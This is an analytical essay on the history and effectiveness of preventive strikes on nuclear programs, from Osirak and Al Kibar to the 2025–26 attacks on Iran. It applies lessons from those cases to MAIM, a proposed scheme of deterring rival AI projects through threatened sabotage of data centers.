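Israel had good reason to worry about the reactor. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase of the reactor "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had sent hundreds of tanks to fight Israel in 1973. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* points out that Israelis also knew how a country could disguise a weapons program, because they had disguised their own at the Dimona reactor.

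### What Israel tried before bombing

Israel began by asking France to cancel the sale. When that failed, it leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press and warned that "other actions" might follow. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast. But the damage was only partial, and by July 1980 Iraq had the reactor and its first fuel, according to FlaglerLive. Bombs also went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers. In June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel. Two Iraqi engineers on the program were also murdered. Most accounts blame Israel for these killings, though Reiter says only that its agents may have been responsible.

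Iran also tried to destroy the reactor when it bombed the site on September 30, 1980, early in its war with Iraq, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. The CIA concluded that the Iranian jets had hit "only secondary buildings", USC Dornsife reports.

Israel roughly followed an escalation ladder, moving from protests to covert sabotage, assassination and then an open attack. The early steps didn't persuade Iraq or France to stop, perhaps partly because Israel did not claim responsibility for the sabotage, so they could treat it as a security problem and carry on. Iraq did take the danger of an air attack seriously. It put up earth berms and camouflage netting, according to *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment. After Iran's raid, it would have had reason to do that even without Israeli threats.

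Israel's leaders disagreed about the danger. At a security cabinet meeting in October 1980, Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and military intelligence chief Yehoshua Saguy were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and expected a strike to do serious political damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin told the meeting that there would never be another Holocaust, and his view prevailed. He wanted to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterward could have spread radioactive material.

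Eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs in less than two minutes and returned safely. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died, according to an overview by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, republished in *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (Shafaq News, 2021). Three weeks later, Begin's party won an election.

### The case that the strike bought time

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 or when an American-led coalition attacked it in January 1991. People who consider the strike a success give it much of the credit. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the strike had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Ephraim Kam of Tel Aviv University told the BBC that without it Iraq would probably have had a bomb before invading Kuwait, and that a bomb might have kept the United States from intervening (Israel National News).

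The CIA's 1983 assessment supports a more modest version of this claim. The agency called the strike a significant setback that had removed Iraq's quickest ways of getting material for a bomb, at least until someone rebuilt the reactor. It thought rebuilding would take France one to three years, but France never did it.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose article Reiter considers the best defense of the strike, argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to give up plutonium and try to enrich uranium, a harder method that it never mastered. The official American report on Iraq's weapons, written after the 2003 invasion, also says that the strike and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor pushed the country to enrich uranium in secret (Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005)).

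This argument works only if Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb sooner. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make varied by a factor of ten. A very advanced bomb design needs about five kilograms, and Iraq's would probably have needed more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, with uranium packed around the core | Up to 10 kg | 6 months |
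| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA, using only empty spaces in the core | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought that producing even one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Tamsett assumes 25 kilograms a year, far more than any estimate in the table.

All these figures also depend on the assumption that nobody would have stopped Iraq. French technicians were at the site every day under a contract that ran until 1989, and inspectors visited from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have needed much more fuel than normal, which France supplied and could have withheld. The CIA strongly believed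 that Iraq would have had difficulty packing uranium around the core without the French or the IAEA noticing.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others thought Iraq could have evaded inspection. They argued that it could have worked between visits or invented an excuse to keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months after the Iranian raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed at the site during those months, that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, and that the reactor could not run without foreign staff. Reiter's argument is stronger, but it depends on France being willing to offend an important oil supplier.

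The enriched fuel was a more immediate danger than the plutonium, but France had taken precautions with it too. According to American documents reported in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021), a French official told American diplomats in strict confidence in July 1980 that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, to make it unusable in a weapon. Iraq did not know about some of the French precautions, and Israel may not have known either.

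The strike destroyed the reactor, a slow and closely watched route to a bomb, but not its uranium fuel. Iraq still had the fuel in 1990 and planned to use it in a rushed attempt to build a bomb after invading Kuwait, but the Gulf War began before its scientists had solved the technical problems.

### The case that the strike backfired

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. Using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, she found that Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon before the strike was "directionless and disorganized". Saddam had imprisoned two of the program's leading scientists.

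In September 1981, three months after the strike, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the imprisoned scientists. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and eventually put him in charge of the program. According to Reiter, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers are shaky because they come partly from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom former colleagues and weapons inspectors have accused of exaggerating. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a smaller but still very large increase, tenfold in staff and money.

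Iraq also hid the new program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was gone while the real work went on elsewhere. The deception seems to have worked. In June 1983 the CIA could see "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", although Jafar had been back at work for almost two years.

There may not have been much to see, however. Saddam became more determined after the strike, but his scientists made little progress for years, according to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016). In 1985 they promised him a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody dared to tell him. The work progressed only after he put his son-in-law in charge, who bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere.

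By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build a thousand. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Jafar expected the thousand to be ready by 1993 or 1994, with enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year from 1997. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait.

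After the 1991 war, inspectors were shocked to find that weeks of coalition bombing had missed large parts of Iraq's enrichment program because the coalition didn't know they were there. Inspectors had to locate and dismantle the rest. Some of the findings fit Tamsett's argument. Iraq had planned a secret plutonium reactor to replace Osirak, but the IAEA found that it never got past theoretical studies. Iraqi scientists also still had serious problems to solve in designing the bomb itself. Reiter counters that Iraq would have faced the same design problems with plutonium, so it probably would not have had a bomb by 1991 even if Israel had never attacked.

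Reiter thinks the strike caused no substantial delay and may have sped up Iraq's nuclear program, while Braut-Hegghammer calls the effects mixed because the strike also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path. Both have to guess what Saddam would otherwise have done. He told aides repeatedly between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, so he might have started a secret program anyway once he realized how little he could get from Osirak under French supervision. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the strike made Saddam start one sooner.

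The evidence that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by many years is weak. Osirak was unlikely to produce a bomb in the 1980s, and Iraq's failure to get one by 1991 has other explanations, including the chaotic management of its nuclear program. There is better evidence that the strike made Saddam more committed to getting a bomb, though nobody can say by how many years it brought the secret program forward. Iraq lost its chance at a bomb because it invaded Kuwait and then had to admit inspectors with the power to destroy equipment, neither of which Israel could have counted on.

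### The legal and diplomatic response

On June 19, 1981, the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0, with the United States in favor, to condemn the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. *Resolution 487 (1981)* also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

The United States disapproved of the strike but did little about it. Israel had used American F-16s, which it could legally use only in self-defense, and Washington suspended deliveries of more. Secretary of State Alexander Haig then proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. The national security adviser told President Reagan that he didn't have to decide whether Israel had broken American law, and the deliveries resumed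 within months. Farley's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force* says that Israel shrugged off the criticism and that the strike gradually became "respectable".

Begin defended the strike by saying that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction and use them against it. This became known as the Begin doctrine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). The doctrine is probably the closest thing to MAIM that any government has announced, although only one side makes the threat.

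Israel called the strike preemptive (Country Studies), a label that matters in law. The UN Charter forbids the use of force but preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think that a state may also act just before an attack begins. They often cite an American diplomatic letter from the 1840s that limits self-defense to cases where the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer accept a right to use force to prevent an attack that might come years later, because almost any country could use it to justify attacking a rival that was growing stronger.

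By that test, the strike on Osirak was preventive. The reactor had not started up, and even by Israel's estimate it would have needed more than seven months of operation to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Daragahi reports that American officials asked for evidence of weapons work at the site and got only vague worst-case scenarios.

Israel's best legal argument was that time was running out, because it could not safely bomb the reactor once it was operating. Some lawyers think a state may use its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is not imminent. A government could make the same argument for bombing a data center, but it would also have to show that the rival was going to attack.

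The Charter also forbids threats of force. In Resolution 487, the Security Council told Israel to refrain from further strikes "or threats thereof", and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be. A public promise to bomb the data centers of a rival that has not attacked would therefore probably be illegal in itself. The United States and China could each veto a resolution like the one against Israel.

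Iraq had accepted inspections, and the IAEA had found nothing wrong. In its resolution, the Security Council also called the strike a serious threat to the whole inspection system, since a country that might be bombed anyway gains less by letting inspectors in. MAIM's supporters, who want to use the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, would therefore have to protect inspected sites from attack.

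### How Osirak compares with a data center

*Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that Braut-Hegghammer warns against using Iraq to predict what would happen elsewhere. Applying the Iraqi case to AI is an even bigger jump, from nuclear physics to computing, but the comparison shows which conditions made the strike possible.

| Feature | Osirak | A leading AI project | Effect on the threat to strike |
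|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of hitting the target | One exposed building | Large sites that are easy to find and hard to shield | Favors it, for a state with the right missiles |
| Deaths | Eleven | Probably few, at a remote site | Favors it |
| Replacement | One reactor, dependent on France | Many sites, with more under construction | Counts against it |
| Warning | Years, ending in a visible start-up | Years of construction, but perhaps only months of dangerous research | Mixed |
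| Retaliation | No nuclear weapons, and busy fighting Iran | A nuclear-armed rival | Counts heavily against it |
| Secrecy afterward | A hidden program that outsiders largely missed | Hidden research, though large sites remain visible | Counts against it |

The loss of Osirak became permanent because France declined to rebuild the reactor. Many of its underground components survived the bombing, and the CIA estimated that rebuilding would take one to three years, about as long as it takes to build a large data center. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to strike a data center and also cut off the supply of replacement chips.

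Israel also had plenty of time and a clear deadline. Its intelligence services worked on Osirak for five years, according to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, and their deadline was the reactor's start-up, which foreign technicians and inspectors would have seen. An attacker would face a similar deadline with AI, the end of training, but might not see it coming. Even with its advantages, Israel seems to have greatly overestimated the danger.

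Iraq was in no position to retaliate in 1981 because its army was fighting Iran, it had no nuclear weapons, and it shared no border with Israel. It did fire Scud missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, but that was during the Gulf War. Begin could accept the risk of retaliation, and the worst he had to expect from his allies was a delay in aircraft deliveries. Neither the United States nor China could attack the other at such low risk, so the Osirak strike is very weak evidence about whether either would be willing to try.

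Iraq's move to secrecy after the strike would be harder to repeat with data centers. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities and mask their heat, which works for a modest enrichment plant but not for a gigawatt of computer chips. A country whose largest data center was bombed could still hide its research by spreading it across smaller sites.

A strike on a data center could also shut foreigners out. French technicians had been reporting from inside Osirak every day before the strike, and nobody outside Iraq had comparable access for ten years afterward. Rival governments have no such access to each other's AI laboratories today, so they have less to lose, but a strike would make such access harder to get.

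Other governments also learned from the raid. Reiter writes that North Korea and Iran, like Iraq, began to disperse and conceal their nuclear facilities after 1981. A History News Network article calls the strike's benefit to Israel a one-time gain, because later attackers would face scattered, hardened targets and know less about their locations.

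## What do other strikes on nuclear programs, and strikes called off, add?

Governments have attacked nuclear sites more than a dozen times since 1942, and the strike on Osirak is the best known. To find out whether strikes work, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and judged how much each had delayed the target country's efforts to build a bomb. They included wartime attacks as well as surprise raids in peacetime.

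The peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programs slightly. The wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. The raid set back production by a few months, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

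The finding about peacetime rests on very little evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Historians dispute whether the first raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Reiter, the skeptic about Osirak, also studied attacks on chemical and biological programs and concluded that preventive strikes "generally fail", according to the academic blog Duck of Minerva.

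Fuhrmann and Kreps also noticed that the strikes that did cause delay came when the target was still far from a weapon. Strikes that early are the hardest to justify, legally or otherwise. An attacker hitting chip factories to slow a rival's AI would have the same problem.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's companion study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, is more encouraging for supporters of MAIM. It found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seems to deter attackers. States accept serious consequences if they are frightened enough of what a particular country would do with the bomb. They are more likely to attack countries that are authoritarian or that they have already fought. But nearly all the targets lacked nuclear weapons, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of retaliation of the kind China or the United States could threaten.

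One attack resembles the enforcement of an agreement. In January 1993 the US Navy fired missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors. Fuhrmann writes that the attack significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. Iraq had lost a war two years earlier and could do almost nothing to retaliate.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel wanted to stop Syria from making plutonium for a bomb. Its best evidence was a set of photographs taken inside the building, which Israeli spies had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

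Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Bush, who had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that didn't exist, declined. He wrote in his memoir that the Air Force could have destroyed the target, "no sweat", but that bombing a country with no warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel had the same photographs and bombed the reactor itself.

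The strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor is the clearest success on record. The online defense magazine 19FortyFive argues that strikes rarely deter a determined government, but treats Al Kibar as the exception. The reactor was nearly ready to operate, and nobody has found a second one. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, but the IAEA still found traces of a reactor. There is no useful estimate of the delay, because Syria isn't known to have tried again. Its civil war began in 2011, and the Islamic State captured the area around the site in 2014.

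Syria was an unusually easy case, however. Fuhrmann points out that its program, like Iraq's in 1981, depended on one site. It also depended on a foreign supplier. The lack of a plutonium plant made the program easier to end, but also suggests that Syria was further from a bomb than the reactor alone implied.

Syria did not retaliate, probably in part because Israel kept quiet about the attack, which it did not officially admit until 2018. Syria said the jets had hit an unused military building. This let President Bashar al-Assad leave the attack unanswered without looking weak or admitting to a secret reactor. Few governments condemned the raid, whereas the Security Council had voted unanimously to condemn the Osirak strike.

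A strike on a data center would be harder to keep quiet. A company that lost a gigawatt of chips would have to give its customers and investors some explanation, and commercial satellites would photograph the wreckage within days. Secrecy would also undercut deterrence, as it does with covert sabotage. An attacker could still avoid boasting without any disadvantage to itself, and this might make it easier for the victim not to retaliate.

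### The strike on China that the United States decided against

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the United States "seriously pondered" crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither idea led to an attack, but their paper cites both to show that people contemplate extreme measures when a rival is about to become much stronger.

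John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, partly because he expected Mao Zedong's government to become more aggressive once it had one. According to Fuhrmann, his options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and attacking the plants with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested.

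After Kennedy's death, a State Department planner argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, but they would reconsider striking its nuclear sites if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

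A strike might not have stopped China's first nuclear test, because an attack on the sites that most worried American analysts could have left the material for the bomb untouched. The analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium, and in August 1964 they thought China would probably not have enough until after the end of the year. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant they believed was unfinished.

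The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 is evidence against the idea that a great power would bomb a rival's strategic project in peacetime. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons at the time and China had none, and the military balance will probably never again favor an American strike as much. The fear behind the plans also turned out to be exaggerated, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

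A supporter of MAIM could reply that Johnson's advisers held back because they thought they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and that nobody could tolerate a rival's superintelligence. That is fair, but it depends on leaders accepting a disputed forecast, whereas Kennedy already knew what an atomic bomb could do.

### Sabotage in Iran before the bombing

Iran's nuclear program is the best example of a state's enemies moving up an escalation ladder like MAIM's. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, broke some centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

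Even a short delay can be useful if diplomats use the time to negotiate. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium and accept strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Sanctions did more than Stuxnet to produce the agreement, though sabotage may have helped by delaying the program. Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing its limits.

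Later sabotage may have made matters worse. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60% purity for the first time, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. It announced the step as a response to the explosion, though it might eventually have taken it anyway to gain bargaining power. The 60% uranium it has since produced is now the biggest worry about its program.

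### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, saying Iran would soon be able to build nuclear weapons quickly. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building any. The two claims are compatible, because Iran had most of the material and know-how it needed but had apparently not decided to go ahead. On June 22, American aircraft and missiles struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

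Iran's position just short of a bomb may have brought it the risks of a nuclear program without the protection of a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how Iran first used its program for leverage, but by 2024 had to treat it as a vulnerability to protect. The program eventually invited an attack rather than deterring one.

Estimates of the delay differed from the start. Trump said the sites had been obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant takes years, but a country that has saved its most highly enriched uranium and a few hundred centrifuges might make material for one bomb much sooner.

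Iran fired missiles at Israel for 12 days. It also attacked an American base in Qatar once, after giving warning, and nobody there died. A ceasefire followed the next day. At the end of that month, the countries that had struck Iran appeared to have suffered fairly little in return.

The ceasefire lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier, and PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that they reached no deal but planned technical talks for the following week. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records new damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. One strike damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Iran's only working nuclear power station.

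This time Iran retaliated across the Gulf, including against Amazon's data centers. The war was still unresolved in early December. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports and that Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials threatened that if they couldn't export oil, nobody in the region would. According to a December 4 headline on CBS News' *Live Updates*, Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

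The attackers therefore returned well before the two years the Pentagon had estimated were up. This fits the argument that a government relying on strikes has to keep making them. It doesn't prove the shorter estimate was right, because the attackers had other aims in 2026, including weakening Iran's government and missile forces.

### What Iran lost and what it kept

The IAEA assesses that the June 2025 attacks affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities: seven that had held nuclear material and one unfinished reactor. It confirms that 13 were unaffected. Iran says the attackers also hit the remaining one, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran's other three enrichment plants were destroyed or severely damaged, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026), which cites a confidential IAEA report seen by Reuters.

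Experts think most of Iran's highly enriched uranium survived the bombing. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the bombing began. Further enrichment, which could take only weeks, would make that enough for nine or ten weapons, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance.

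Iran also kept most of its expertise. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, but the program had trained people for decades. Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that Iran, unlike Iraq or Syria, had the skilled people to rebuild without foreign help. They also warned that its sites were scattered and that some might be secret. They thought an attack unlikely because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024.

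Outsiders know much less than they did before the strikes. For example, Iran told the IAEA about the new Isfahan plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats think it is inside the tunnel complex where much of the uranium was stored.

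Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September but canceled them in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. In February 2026 Iran said that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Inspectors got into the undamaged power station in early June. They had seen nothing else by September, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The four governments said there was no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out.

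Iran had restricted inspections long before the strikes, so they didn't cause all the gaps in what inspectors know. Since February 2021, for instance, the IAEA has been unable to check the workshops that make centrifuges. But before June 2025 inspectors regularly measured the uranium, and now the IAEA can't say how much there is or where it is. The United States, which helped bomb the sites, is offering $20 million for intelligence about the program.

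Public evidence therefore cannot establish whether Iran has resumed work in secret. Before the second war, the IAEA saw vehicles coming and going around the Isfahan tunnel entrance, possibly for repairs, to remove uranium or for some other reason. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests the case for building a weapon may be growing inside Iran, and describes alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Ephraim Asculai, a former Israeli atomic energy official, said in November that the strikes had caused a significant delay but Iran could rebuild (Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* (2026)).

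*Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, says Israel managed to "incapacitate" all three countries' programs. That is right about Syria but too strong for Iran. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Ynet, said "the capability is largely still there".

A strike could also wreck an AI project's buildings but leave its best model's weights intact and, like the uranium, hard for outsiders to trace.

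### Strikes on nuclear-armed rivals

The cases differ so much that an average would mean very little.

| Case | Estimated delay | Retaliation | The program afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | None | No known attempt to rebuild |
| China, early 1960s | No strike | None | First bomb in 1964 |
| Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years | Twelve days of missiles at Israel, one attack on an American base | Uranium unaccounted for, inspectors kept out of damaged sites |
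| Iran, from February 2026 | Significant, but without an agreed figure | Attacks across the Gulf, in a war still unresolved in December | Status unknown |

None of these countries had nuclear weapons at the time. No government is known to have attacked a nuclear-armed rival's strategic program in peacetime, although several have considered it. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but President Eisenhower rejected the idea.

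The Soviet Union came closer in 1969, when it seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites while the two countries' troops were fighting along their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, and the Americans made clear that they disapproved. The Soviet Union didn't attack, even though China, which had nuclear weapons by then, had few ways of delivering them to Soviet cities.

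The hints alarmed China's leaders so much that they left Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. They also agreed to negotiate about the border, which many historians credit to the Soviet threats. A threat against a nuclear power's weapons program can therefore win a concession, but this one concerned the border dispute, and China went on building its arsenal.

The closest examples of an actual attack on a nuclear power's program came during wars. In 1991, while coalition aircraft were bombing Iraq, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers, some of them part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. This is the best evidence that a nuclear power can lose strategic assets to a conventional attack without using nuclear weapons, although Ukraine was already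 at war, as Iran was when it hit Amazon's data centers.

### Strikes called off

Governments have usually decided not to strike, even against countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes at least half a dozen plans that were never carried out, besides the American plan against China. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona in 1967, probably before Israel had a usable bomb. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant, and Washington did not respond positively. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared international condemnation.

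Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes in the same period. States that seriously considered striking therefore did so in peacetime perhaps one time in four, and probably less often, since some abandoned plans must still be secret. The attacks on Iran raise the share a little.

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later said the administration was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. Instead, it negotiated an agreement that froze North Korea's production of plutonium for eight years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since. A government comparing North Korea with Iran might conclude that stopping short of a bomb is more dangerous than building one.

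### Threats that leave no strike to count

A list of strikes is a biased sample for judging what threats can do. If a threat persuades a country to give up its program, there is no strike and usually no record. Only the most determined governments continue their programs until somebody bombs them, and those governments are the most likely to rebuild.

Suppose 20 countries are tempted to build a nuclear bomb, and their enemies threaten to attack any that try. Fifteen hold back, five go ahead and are attacked, and only one of those five gives up for good. Sixteen of the 20 countries (80%) end up without a bomb, but a historian who looked only at the strikes would find a success rate of 20%.

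The second figure is misleading too, because some of the 15 might have held back even without the threat. If 12 of them would have, the threat and the strikes together stopped four of the eight countries that would otherwise have built a bomb, a true success rate of 50%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the poor record of strikes can't show that threats of strikes fail.

Attackers also bias the record in the opposite direction, because they tend to strike when they expect to succeed, as Israel could against a single reactor in the Syrian desert. The strikes they called off would probably have gone worse. Fuhrmann and Kreps partly correct for this by including attacks that governments seriously considered, but they can't include threats that worked before anyone drew up a plan.

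In a few known cases, pressure worked without a strike. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) describes how, in the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea not to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium and pressed Taiwan to shut down a reactor. Both gave way, but both depended on the United States for their defense, and the US threat was to withdraw that protection, not to bomb them. China doesn't depend on the United States for its defense, so these cases are better evidence for using leverage over allies than for MAIM.

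Iran is harder to classify. American and Israeli leaders threatened it for about 20 years, during which it enriched a great deal of uranium but never built a bomb. The threats may be part of the reason. If so, they worked for a long time, and the 2025 strikes punished a country that was still holding back from building one. A threat restrains a government only if it expects to be left alone as long as it complies. Hendrycks and his coauthors want rivals to stop short of an intelligence recursion, but a rival that had watched what happened to Iran would have reason to doubt that stopping there was any safer than going ahead.
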